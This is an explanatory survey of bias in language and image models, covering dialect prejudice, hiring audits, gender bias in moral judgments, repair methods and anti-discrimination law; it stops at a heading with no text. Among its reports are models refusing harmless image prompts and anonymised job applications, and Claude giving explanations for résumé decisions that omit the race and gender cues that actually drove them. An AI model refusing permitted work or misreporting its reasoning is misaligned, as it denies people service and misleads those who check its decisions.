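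Over ten such tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average for pairings that went against the usual association. Three other models, including DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern in most of the tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite for race and gender, using more tokens for the stereotyped pairings. "IAT", for implicit association test, appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, so it often identified what the researchers were testing. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instructions went against a stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when they followed one.

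Longer reasoning doesn't hurt anyone by itself, since the instructions had already given the model the right answer. The effect also appeared with flowers and insects, so it may arise whenever a task departs from a familiar pairing, whether or not prejudice is involved. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reasoning model forms an early guess and tends to reflect for longer when its later steps conflict with that guess. This would explain the token counts without assuming that the model has anything like a human's hidden attitude.

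### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence that direct and indirect tests can disagree comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and translations of the same tweets into standard American English. Without mentioning race, they put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be", then compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

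When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked with them most strongly were all positive, such as "brilliant", but when the models saw only text in African American English, the strongest were all negative. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same results, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't fully explain the difference.

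Hofmann and colleagues also had the models decide imaginary trials in which a text by the defendant was the only evidence. These are the combined results:

| Decision | Defendant wrote in AAL | Defendant wrote in standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict, for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death instead of life in prison, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Because a tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of murder, it is easy to attribute the difference to the dialect. For the same reason, the figures can't show how large the effect would be in a case with real evidence. The totals also include small models such as GPT-2, which nobody would use for a legal decision.

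Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer models rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated AAL worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap grew when both versions of a tweet appeared together. The pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. Hofmann and colleagues got much kinder answers when they named African Americans, but Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect and deliberately avoided naming any group of people. The two results may not conflict, because training a model to speak well of Black people may not change how it responds to the name of a dialect.

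### A worked paired test

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 job applications and gives each one to the model twice, in separate conversations, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B. Each time, the model decides whether to offer an interview.

| Result | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Interview for both | 300 |
| Interview for A only | 90 |
| Interview for B only | 60 |
| Interview for neither | 550 |

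Group A gets interviews 39% of the time and group B 36%. Only the 150 pairs with different results can show whether the name mattered. If it didn't, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, so the auditor would expect 75 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √150/2, or about 6.1. In fact, 90 pairs favour A, which is 15 more than expected, or 2.45 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time.

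With 100 pairs and the same rates, the model would favour A in nine pairs and B in six. A split at least that uneven happens by chance 61% of the time. The estimated gap is three percentage points in both tests, but the margin of error is about 2.4 points with 1,000 pairs and 7.6 with 100. A non-significant difference in the smaller test would therefore not be evidence that the model is fair.

The auditor also has to keep the pairs together in the analysis. If 39% and 36% are compared as if they came from two unrelated sets of 1,000 applications, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 17% of the time without any bias, so the auditor would miss the bias. Most of the variation in such a comparison comes from some applications being stronger than others, and pairing removes that variation.

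A gap that chance can't explain may still be small. The B group's rate is 92% of the A group's, so the model would easily pass the regulators' 80% rule. But if 100,000 people in group B applied, about 3,000 of them would lose an interview because of their names.

The result is more trustworthy if the auditor uses many names for each group, since a single name can also suggest a person's age or class. Submitting some applications twice under the same name shows how often the model changes its answer at random. An auditor who compares 20 pairs of groups should expect about one "significant" result at the 5% level even if the model treats everyone alike.

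### Why audits disagree

Most of the audits so far found a disadvantage for groups that have long faced discrimination, but *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged men more severely than women. Its test, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and asks whether it was reasonable. Each scenario has one version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". Ten models answered, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro then scored the answers.

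In conflicts between partners, the score for putting all the blame on the writer averaged 83% for men and 60% for women. In public disputes, such as one over credit for work, the averages were 69% and 63%. Women also got more sympathy and more explanations of why they might have acted as they did. Using GPT-5.4 as the scorer hardly changed the results. Three volunteers who compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the writers' sex mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

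In the partner scenarios, changing the writer from a man to a woman also changed the girlfriend to a boyfriend, so the 23-point gap could come from harshness towards men, protectiveness towards women, or both. The public disputes changed only the writer's sex, so the six-point gap is easier to interpret.

*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint from October 2026 that varied the sex of both people in 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum. In the four models tested, the odds of blaming the person under judgment were 9 to 52% lower if that person was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times higher if the other person was a woman. Much of the gap in GAMA-Bench's partner scenarios may therefore depend on the sex of the partner affected. The article also mentions a study in which men received only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to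 7, and another in which three of ten models showed no difference in some conditions.

Measured bias also depends on how much room a task leaves for judgment. In GAMA-Bench, the gaps tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious. Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 had the smallest gap in full blame between partners, 7.5 points, but its rates were high for both, at 96% for men and 88% for women. ByteDance's Doubao, which blamed people less readily, had a gap of 37.4 points. A small gap can mean that a model is even-handed or that it gives almost everyone the same answer.

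The direction of the bias found in a hiring test can depend on the test's format. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to divide two jobs between two candidates, it tended to give the better job to the White candidate. When they described one person at a time and asked for a yes or a no, GPT-4 approved favourable roles for members of marginalised groups 97% of the time and for others 93% of the time.

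A ranking can turn a tiny preference into a consistent advantage. If a model rates one candidate 7.1 and the other 7.0, both will pass a threshold of 5, but the first will win every direct comparison. Testers should evaluate a recruitment tool in the format the employer will use, because a test of single applications can miss a bias that appears when the tool ranks ten people at once.

Reasoning can also change the results, but not consistently. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Bai and colleagues' association test to compare models with reasoning on and off, and found less bias in some cases when it was on. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction from reasoning, and Si and colleagues found that it sometimes widened the gap between men and women. Because the effect varies, an audit of a model with reasoning off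 is weak evidence of how biased the same model is with it on.

### Following a bias back through training

To find where a bias came from, someone with enough access can measure it in the training data, the base model and the tuned model. The same measure has to work at each stage, so completing a sentence is usually a fairer test than an interview. The combination of results suggests where to look next:

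| Training data | Base model | Tuned model | Likely place to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Equally biased | Equally biased | The data, which later training left uncorrected |
| Biased | More biased | About the same as the base model | The training method, the settings, or a mismatch between prompts and data |
| Biased | Biased | Unbiased on direct questions only | Tuning that changed the stated answers |
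| Little bias | Little bias | Biased | Example answers, ratings or company policy |
| Little bias | Little bias | Biased only after many decisions | The feedback that the model receives while in use |

Researchers can trace dialect prejudice through much of this sequence. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) estimates that AAL makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some of the web text that looks like AAL is parody by people who don't speak it. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 showed the prejudice without any preference training, so in those models it can't have come from raters.

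To examine the effect of training on human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt revealed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| That the people were African American | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only a text in AAL | −1.15 | −1.03 |

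The improvement in the first row is statistically significant and the one in the second row isn't. A possible explanation, according to Hofmann and colleagues, is that developers remove open racism because they know about it, while common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Preference training may also add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in AAL and often scored them lower.

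This makes the data the most likely origin but doesn't prove it. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than the use of human feedback, and outsiders can't retrain either of them on different text. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers trained existing models further on tweets by American partisans and found that the models took on the biases in the tweets. This kind of experiment shows that text can cause a bias, but not that it caused the bias in a particular commercial model.

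The harsher treatment of men seems to have a different origin. Si and colleagues compared small Qwen3 models from different stages of training, and the tuned versions often used more punitive language about men than the base version did. This suggests that the harshness came from post-training, as the preference for China in the same company's models also appeared to. The researchers couldn't tell whether the example answers, the ratings or something else caused this. Base models also write less orderly advice, so part of the difference may come from how well each version understood the task.

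### Stereotypes about people who don't exist

Some biases can't have come from training data because they concern groups that researchers invented. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, used a hiring game that psychologists had already tried on people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional town and fills 40 jobs, one at a time. For each job, one person applies from each of four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The player earns a point for each successful hire. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know that.

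Suppose a player happens to hire a Tufa as the first doctor. Such a hire works out nine times out of ten, and a player who wants points then has no reason to try anyone else, so the next doctor is also a Tufa. A run like this lasts ten hires on average before one fails, and the game has only about ten jobs in each class, so the player may never find out that a Weki would have been just as good a doctor. If the first janitor happens to be a Weki, the same process fills the janitor jobs with Wekis.

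To measure this, Wu and colleagues calculated how unevenly each group's jobs were spread over the four classes:

stratification = log₂ 4 − average over groups of (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the share of a group's jobs that fall in each class. The score is 0 if every group's jobs are spread evenly and 2 if every group works in one class only. The last column of the table translates the scores into shares, assuming that the rest of a group's jobs are divided equally among the other three classes.

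| Player | Stratification | Share of each group's jobs in its main class |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | about 53% |
| People | 0.84 | about 76% |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 | about 90% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | about 98% |

Random choice doesn't score zero because ten or so jobs per group rarely come out perfectly even.

Two other results support this explanation. First, the groups ended up in different jobs from one game to the next, about as unpredictably as when people played, so the models weren't relying on how the names sounded. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without written reasoning, was an exception. It had a very high stratification score of 1.79, but its assignments varied much less between games than other models' did, so the names or their order may have played a part. Second, when the researchers cut the chance of success to 10%, early hires usually failed,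 the models tried more groups, and most models stratified less. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made little difference.

The stereotypes were new, but the models may have learned the habit behind them from people, who also stuck with what had worked when they played the game. This habit doesn't hurt the player in this game, because all the groups are equally good. It harms the applicants, whom the models were not told to consider.

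Real applications contain more than the name of a group, which should reduce the risk. In a version of the game about finding cities for refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the score by an average of 0.70, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The risk also depends on memory. An agent that keeps a record of its past hires can build up such a pattern, unlike a tool that handles each application in a fresh conversation.

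A bias can also form when models interact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let groups of language models interact until they settled on shared conventions. The groups developed strong preferences for particular conventions even when the models showed no such preference individually, so testing each model separately would have missed the bias.

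### Copying reports of bias, and preferring machine-written text

A model's bias can come from training data that an auditor wouldn't think to count. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied economic decisions, in which people are often swayed by what others do. They told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen how other people had behaved in cases where the behaviour clearly revealed nothing about what those people wanted, and the models followed it anyway. They conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling, because a model may copy the behaviour a paper describes. Searching the training data for prejudiced opinions would miss a paper that documents and condemns a prejudice, though it could have the same effect.

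*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models also prefer text written by language models. A related study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models rated their own writing above other models' writing, even when human annotators considered the texts equally good. This could matter to a job applicant who writes a cover letter without a model's help when a model is the first to read it.

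The cause of the preference for machine-written text is open to dispute. Marin-Llobet and colleagues consider it unlikely to come from training data, and they use the preference as evidence that models don't merely mirror people. That conclusion seems premature, because preference training rewards a certain style of answer, and a model trained this way could favour the same style when it judges writing. It would then prefer machine-written text for a style that came from the raters. Recent web text also contains a lot of machine-written material, so a model may favour such text simply because it resembles the training data. Or the machine-written text may be better, although the human ratings make that a poor explanation of a model's preference for its own writing.

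These explanations make different predictions. If preference training is responsible, the bias should be much weaker in the base model than in the chat model made from it. If familiarity is responsible, the base model should also have the bias, most strongly for the text it assigns the highest probability. Editing human text into the usual chatbot style, without changing its content, would show how much style contributes.

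### Are models more biased than people, and getting worse?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that language models exaggerate human biases and that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. Both are harder to support than the claim that the biases are widespread, which few people dispute. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026), for example, reports that all 23 models tested by the AI security company Giskard reproduced harmful associations, in ten languages.

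To show that models exaggerate human bias, researchers need people and models to do the same task. Both played Wu and colleagues' game, and the leading models stratified more than people did. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison is looser. They report that the models' stereotypes about speakers of AAL were more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people, but the people in those earlier surveys chose adjectives for a named ethnic group. They might have given harsher answers if they had been shown tweets in dialect. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their association scores with human ones. In Lee and Lai's tests, o3-mini's effects were similar in size to those found in people, and DeepSeek-R1's were notably smaller. So models exaggerate human bias on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

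The claim about successive generations rests partly on comparisons of size:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Smaller and larger models | More dialect prejudice in larger ones, but less open prejudice |
| Bai and colleagues | Eight models of different sizes | Stronger word associations in larger ones, but no link between size and biased decisions |
| Wu and colleagues | Older and newer, smaller and larger models | More stratification in newer and larger ones |

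A company can release a small model after a large one, so a larger model isn't necessarily newer. In Wu and colleagues' hiring game, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, whose score was close to that of random choice. Haiku may have seemed fair only because it made little use of what it learned about earlier hires. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models stratify more because they draw more precise conclusions from past results.

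GAMA-Bench happens to include three pairs of successive models from the same companies, so its figures allow a direct check. These are the gaps between men and women in the full-blame score, in percentage points:

| Older and newer model | Conflicts between partners | Public disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 25.6, then 22.3 | 9.4, then 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0, then 22.3 | 11.3, then 10.5 |
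| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32.5, then 18.0 | 9.4, then 4.9 |

The gap shrank in five of the six comparisons, which shows that bias doesn't have to grow with every release. The evidence is too limited to establish a downward trend, because it covers only three pairs of models and one kind of bias, and each model answered each prompt only once. Si and colleagues found larger gaps in bigger models within the Qwen3 family, so size and generation can have opposite effects on bias.

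Settling the question would require running the same tests, with the same prompts and settings, on every version of a model. Outsiders can't do this when companies withdraw old versions, as they often do. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to keep old models available to researchers and to provide copies from each stage of training, so that auditors can separate the effects of the original training text from those of tuning.

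## Correcting a biased model

A developer who knows where a bias came from can rule out most possible repairs. For example, changing the temperature setting won't fix a label that records a manager's prejudice, and better labels won't help a group that is missing from the data.

| Where to intervene | What it can fix | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing groups, prejudiced labels, one-sided captions | Sharpening in later steps | New data and a full retraining |
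| Training objective | Neglect of a group too small to affect the average error | Wrong labels, which may even count for more | Noisier training |
| Tuning afterwards | Unwanted outputs on familiar kinds of request | Associations that the tuning never touched | Side effects on other groups, and overshooting |
| Instructions | Behaviour that the model can change when told to | Cues that affect decisions despite the instruction | Very little money, but a new test for every new prompt |
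| Internal edits | The influence of one attribute, such as gender | Attributes that nobody looked for | Access to the model's weights, and some general ability |

### How much data to add

Suppose women make up 40% of an occupation, and a developer wants an image generator to show that share. Making women 40% of the training images won't achieve this if a later step squares the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 does. Odds of 40 to 60 then become 1,600 to 3,600, and women appear in only 31% of the pictures.

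To find the share that would work, the developer can run the calculation backwards. For a target share *t* and a process that raises the odds to the power *k*, the share *d* in the data has to satisfy

*d*/(1 − *d*) = (*t*/(1 − *t*))^(1/*k*).

With *t* = 0.4 and *k* = 2, the right-hand side is √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, so women should make up about 45% of the images. Stronger sharpening makes the target harder to hit:

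| Power *k* | Share needed in the data for 40% in the outputs | Share in the outputs if the data are one point short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 45% | 38% |
| 5 | 48% | 35% |
| 10 | 49% | 31% |

Nobody knows *k* in a real system, and one number may not describe the process. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites a generator that showed women in about 10% of its pictures of engineers after training on data with 25%. Squaring the odds gives 10%, but some power will fit any single pair of numbers, and a mismatch between captions and prompts could have produced the same gap.

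Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, describe an open problem in which someone wants a generator to show women in each profession as often as American labour statistics do, and must decide what share of the training data should be women. They write that matching the data to the target isn't enough and that no current training method produces the desired result. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that women fell short of their share of the workforce by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. SDXL, one of the most widely used versions, was more skewed than the older version 1.5.

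Adding data can still help if it is the right kind. One method is to add counterfactual examples, which are copies of the training sentences with the genders reversed, so that "the doctor lost his keys" also appears as "the doctor lost her keys". In 2018 the team that had counted cooks in photographs tried this on programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs had scored about 21 points higher when the right answer fitted a stereotype about jobs. Training on the swapped text, combined with debiased word embeddings, removed the difference on the team's test with little loss of performance on other tests. Swapping works best when only a few words indicate the group a person belongs to. There is no simple swap for a dialect or a career history, and the GPT-4o rewrites of science answers in the style of English learners helped on four questions but not on the fifth.

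### Changing what training rewards

A developer who can't collect more examples from a small group can give the existing ones more weight. If the group supplies 3% of the data, counting each of its errors about 32 times during training gives it as much influence as everyone else combined. This should reduce the delay in learning about small groups.

The price is noise, because the model now depends heavily on a few examples. A standard formula for weighted averages puts the equivalent number of unweighted examples at

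(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*²,

where *w* is the weight of each example. With 9,700 examples at weight 1 and 300 at weight 32.3, the result is about 1,160, so by this measure the developer has given up almost nine-tenths of the data.

Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that the effect of reweighting on large neural networks shrank as training went on, unless the developer also used something like weight decay. A model with enough weights can eventually fit nearly every training example, and an error close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by 32. Reweighting also does not correct biased labels. In Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical hiring model, giving women's ratings more weight would also give more weight to the managers' prejudice.

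### Whether to repair a model after training

Most developers leave the training data alone and adjust the finished model. Biderman and colleagues argue that such repairs hide a behaviour without explaining it, and they cite evidence that safety tuning is brittle. Further tuning on harmless data can undo it, and people can get round it by phrasing a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Much of this evidence concerns dangerous requests, but they also cite work in which biases from the original training survived later tuning.

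The case for repairing models after training is partly practical. A biased product affects people now, and nobody knows when a science of training will be ready. An employer who rents a model from OpenAI or Google couldn't retrain it. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary.

Tuning can also work directly on a model's outputs, so the developer doesn't need to know how the data produced them. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) steer an image generator towards whatever distribution the user chooses. They set a split of 75% young and 25% old people while also reducing gender and race bias. *Debias Anything* (2026) steers whole batches of pictures towards set proportions. Developers can therefore aim for a chosen share, at least after the original training. The claim that no training method delivers one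 is more convincing for ordinary training on chosen data, and for prompts unlike those used in tuning.

Tuning has side effects, however. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured how targeting one bias affected others, using a score that combines a model's command of language with its freedom from stereotypes. On average, methods aimed at race lowered the score by 1.70 points on race itself and by 3.20 on professions.

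Tuning may also overcorrect. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with typically Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The gender gap reversed in much the same way. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

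Gao and colleagues think successive rounds of tuning first overcorrected and later reduced the overcorrection. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but they didn't compare any base model with its tuned version, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. They consider a preference in either direction unfair because the applications were otherwise identical.

### Words added to prompts: DALL-E 2 and Gemini

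In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly White men when people asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to some prompts without showing them to the user. People discovered this when they asked for a person holding a sign, without specifying its text, and the added words sometimes appeared on it. Biderman and colleagues call the resulting diversity superficial because the model's associations stayed the same. With DALL-E 3, in 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT expand short prompts into detailed ones, which users could read.

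Google had a more public failure in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot drew people of colour as German soldiers of 1943 and as America's founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the product to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious, refusing some harmless prompts. In late August, Google began restoring the feature with a newer image model, starting with paying users.

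An imaginary engineer can be of any sex or race, but historical facts mostly determine the sex and race of a German soldier in 1943. A correction that ignores this difference will replace stereotypes with historical errors, and a test set of occupations would never reveal them.

Prompts are an imprecise way to correct bias, even for occupations. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with versions meant to produce more varied people. The share of women among Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers went from 0% to 100%, while its nurses and teachers stayed 100% female. The instruction clearly didn't produce a balance, though the percentages are rough because each prompt had only ten pictures. A generator that showed women 74% of the time would produce ten women in a row about one time in 20.

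Counting women can also miss how a picture shows them. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked several image generators for men and women doing the same job. The pictures showed the right sex, but the man did the work while the woman posed for the camera. In all of their examples from Fair Diffusion, an earlier method for correcting bias, the woman was still posing or idle.

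### Telling a hiring model to ignore race and gender

An employer who uses a commercial model can add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. A general reminder about bias did little to improve fairness among Cowgill's engineers, but a language model receives the instruction with every decision, so the instruction might have more effect.

Telling a model not to discriminate works in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with the names changed and tried four anti-discrimination instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of principles. With little else in the prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then kept the same instructions but added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location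 and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They also checked Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision depended on the applicant's apparent group, and none cited race or gender as a factor.

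Later studies support parts of this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same set of résumés, using a program that proposes possible biases and checks for them. The unstated race and gender biases it found ran mostly in the same direction but were smaller, at about 3 to 5 points. Because the prompts differed and the study did not test repairs, it is stronger evidence for the direction of the biases than for their size.

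Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues tested whether an instruction could reduce gender bias in five models, using 60 Japanese-language résumés and 12 pairs of names (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, 2026). Applicants with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender left a gap of 0.14, and the change wasn't statistically significant. The researchers tried only one wording, so a better one may exist.

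They also removed the names, and nearly all of the gap disappeared, as expected, because the man's and woman's applications were then identical. The experiment shows that the names had signalled gender, but not that removing them would be enough for real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that subtle cultural markers still affected decisions about anonymised résumés. Removing names also caused an unexpected problem, because GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

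Asking a model for reasons is no more dependable than asking it to be fair. Across the 18 models in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking for reasons made some less biased and others more biased. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests that this is because reasoning, like other kinds of sharpening, mainly makes a model more confident in the direction it is already heading. If a biased consideration comes up, further reasoning tends to strengthen it, and if none does, the model settles more firmly on a fair answer.

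### Removing a concept from inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can try to remove information about a trait such as gender from the model itself. The idea began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "she" from the list for "he" gives a direction that roughly represents gender. A word such as "nurse" lies some distance along this direction, and a debiasing program can set that distance to zero.

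In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that word embeddings can keep much of their gender bias after correction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity. In an embedding from which researchers had removed the gender direction, the clusters matched the original gender bias of 92.5% of the words, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In another, whose makers had tried to keep gender separate during training, the figure was 85.6%.

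The reason is that words stay close to the other words they were grouped with. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring program could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster over the other without using the gender direction. The developers had used the same quantity to define the bias, remove it and check the result, so the check was bound to succeed. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the information a program could use to discriminate was still there, but not that any particular program would do so.

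Karvonen and Marks applied a more careful version of the idea to language models. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. Their edit works in four steps.

1. Run the model on short texts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjust it for how much each number normally varies, and scale it to length 1. This gives the gender direction *u*.
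3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along that direction, *b*.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation *v* to the halfway point: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

If men average 2 along the direction and women average 6, then *b* is 4. An application at 5.5 moves back by 1.5 to 4, and one at 2.5 moves forward by 1.5 to 4. The components at right angles to the direction don't change.

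On four openly available models, this reduced the gaps to under one percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models. Moving activations to zero instead of the halfway point made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

The study's most persuasive test used a cue that the edit wasn't built from. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White. The unedited models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit also removed most of that preference. This suggests that the direction represents race more generally and not just a set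 of names.

Other researchers have had worse results with similar methods. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, asked models to recommend films to a user with a fixed viewing history, described once as a man and once as a woman. They measured the difference between the two lists on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Removing the gender direction from five layers of Qwen3-32B made the activations for the two prompts almost eight times as similar, yet the difference between the lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. A smaller Qwen model also got worse, for both films and books.

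The two studies may be compatible. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and moved activations to a halfway point, while Lu and colleagues edited only five layers. An open-ended list of films can also change in far more ways than a yes-or-no answer about an interview. Part of the rise may reflect disruption rather than stereotyping, because the measure counts any difference between the lists. A developer can't assume that making the inside of a model look fairer will make its answers fairer.

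An edit that reduces one kind of bias can increase another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), one family of edits reduced gender and race bias by 6 to 34% but increased education bias by 75.5%. A different method reduced education bias by 30.7%.

Conversely, a model can give answers that look fair while retaining the information that could bias them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found this in openly available models that judged mortgage applications. The models treated matched applicants alike, but their activations still distinguished between names associated with different races, and artificially strengthening that signal could reverse decisions. Equal decisions matter more than activations to an applicant today, but a bank that plans to tune the model further has reason to repeat the tests afterwards because the signal remains.

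### What the law requires and forbids

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems, among others, as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act also lets them process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias.

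These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems such as recruitment tools. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The duties on data didn't change. In *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, the European Parliament presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time.

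The United States has no equivalent national law, so the rules depend on the state or city. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, including using postcodes as a stand-in for race. California's employment rules have explicitly covered automated decisions since October 2025. Older discrimination laws apply too. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

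Some corrections may break the law. Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding two points to every woman's score would therefore be unlawful even if the test had marked women down by exactly two points. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. To discard them lawfully, the city would have needed strong evidence that using the exam exposed it to liability. The European Court of Justice held in *Kalanke* (1995) that an employer couldn't automatically prefer women over equally qualified men.

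An American employer can thus get into legal trouble for using a test that screens out one group without good reason, and also for adjusting the results by group. It is usually safer to choose a better target, correct the data or drop a misleading question before anyone applies, and then apply the same rule to every applicant. The law on internal edits is less clear. The formula is the same for everyone, but the developer needed examples sorted by race or sex to build it, and it moves people from different groups in opposite directions. A company should get legal advice before using such an edit in hiring.

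### Testing a correction on new cases

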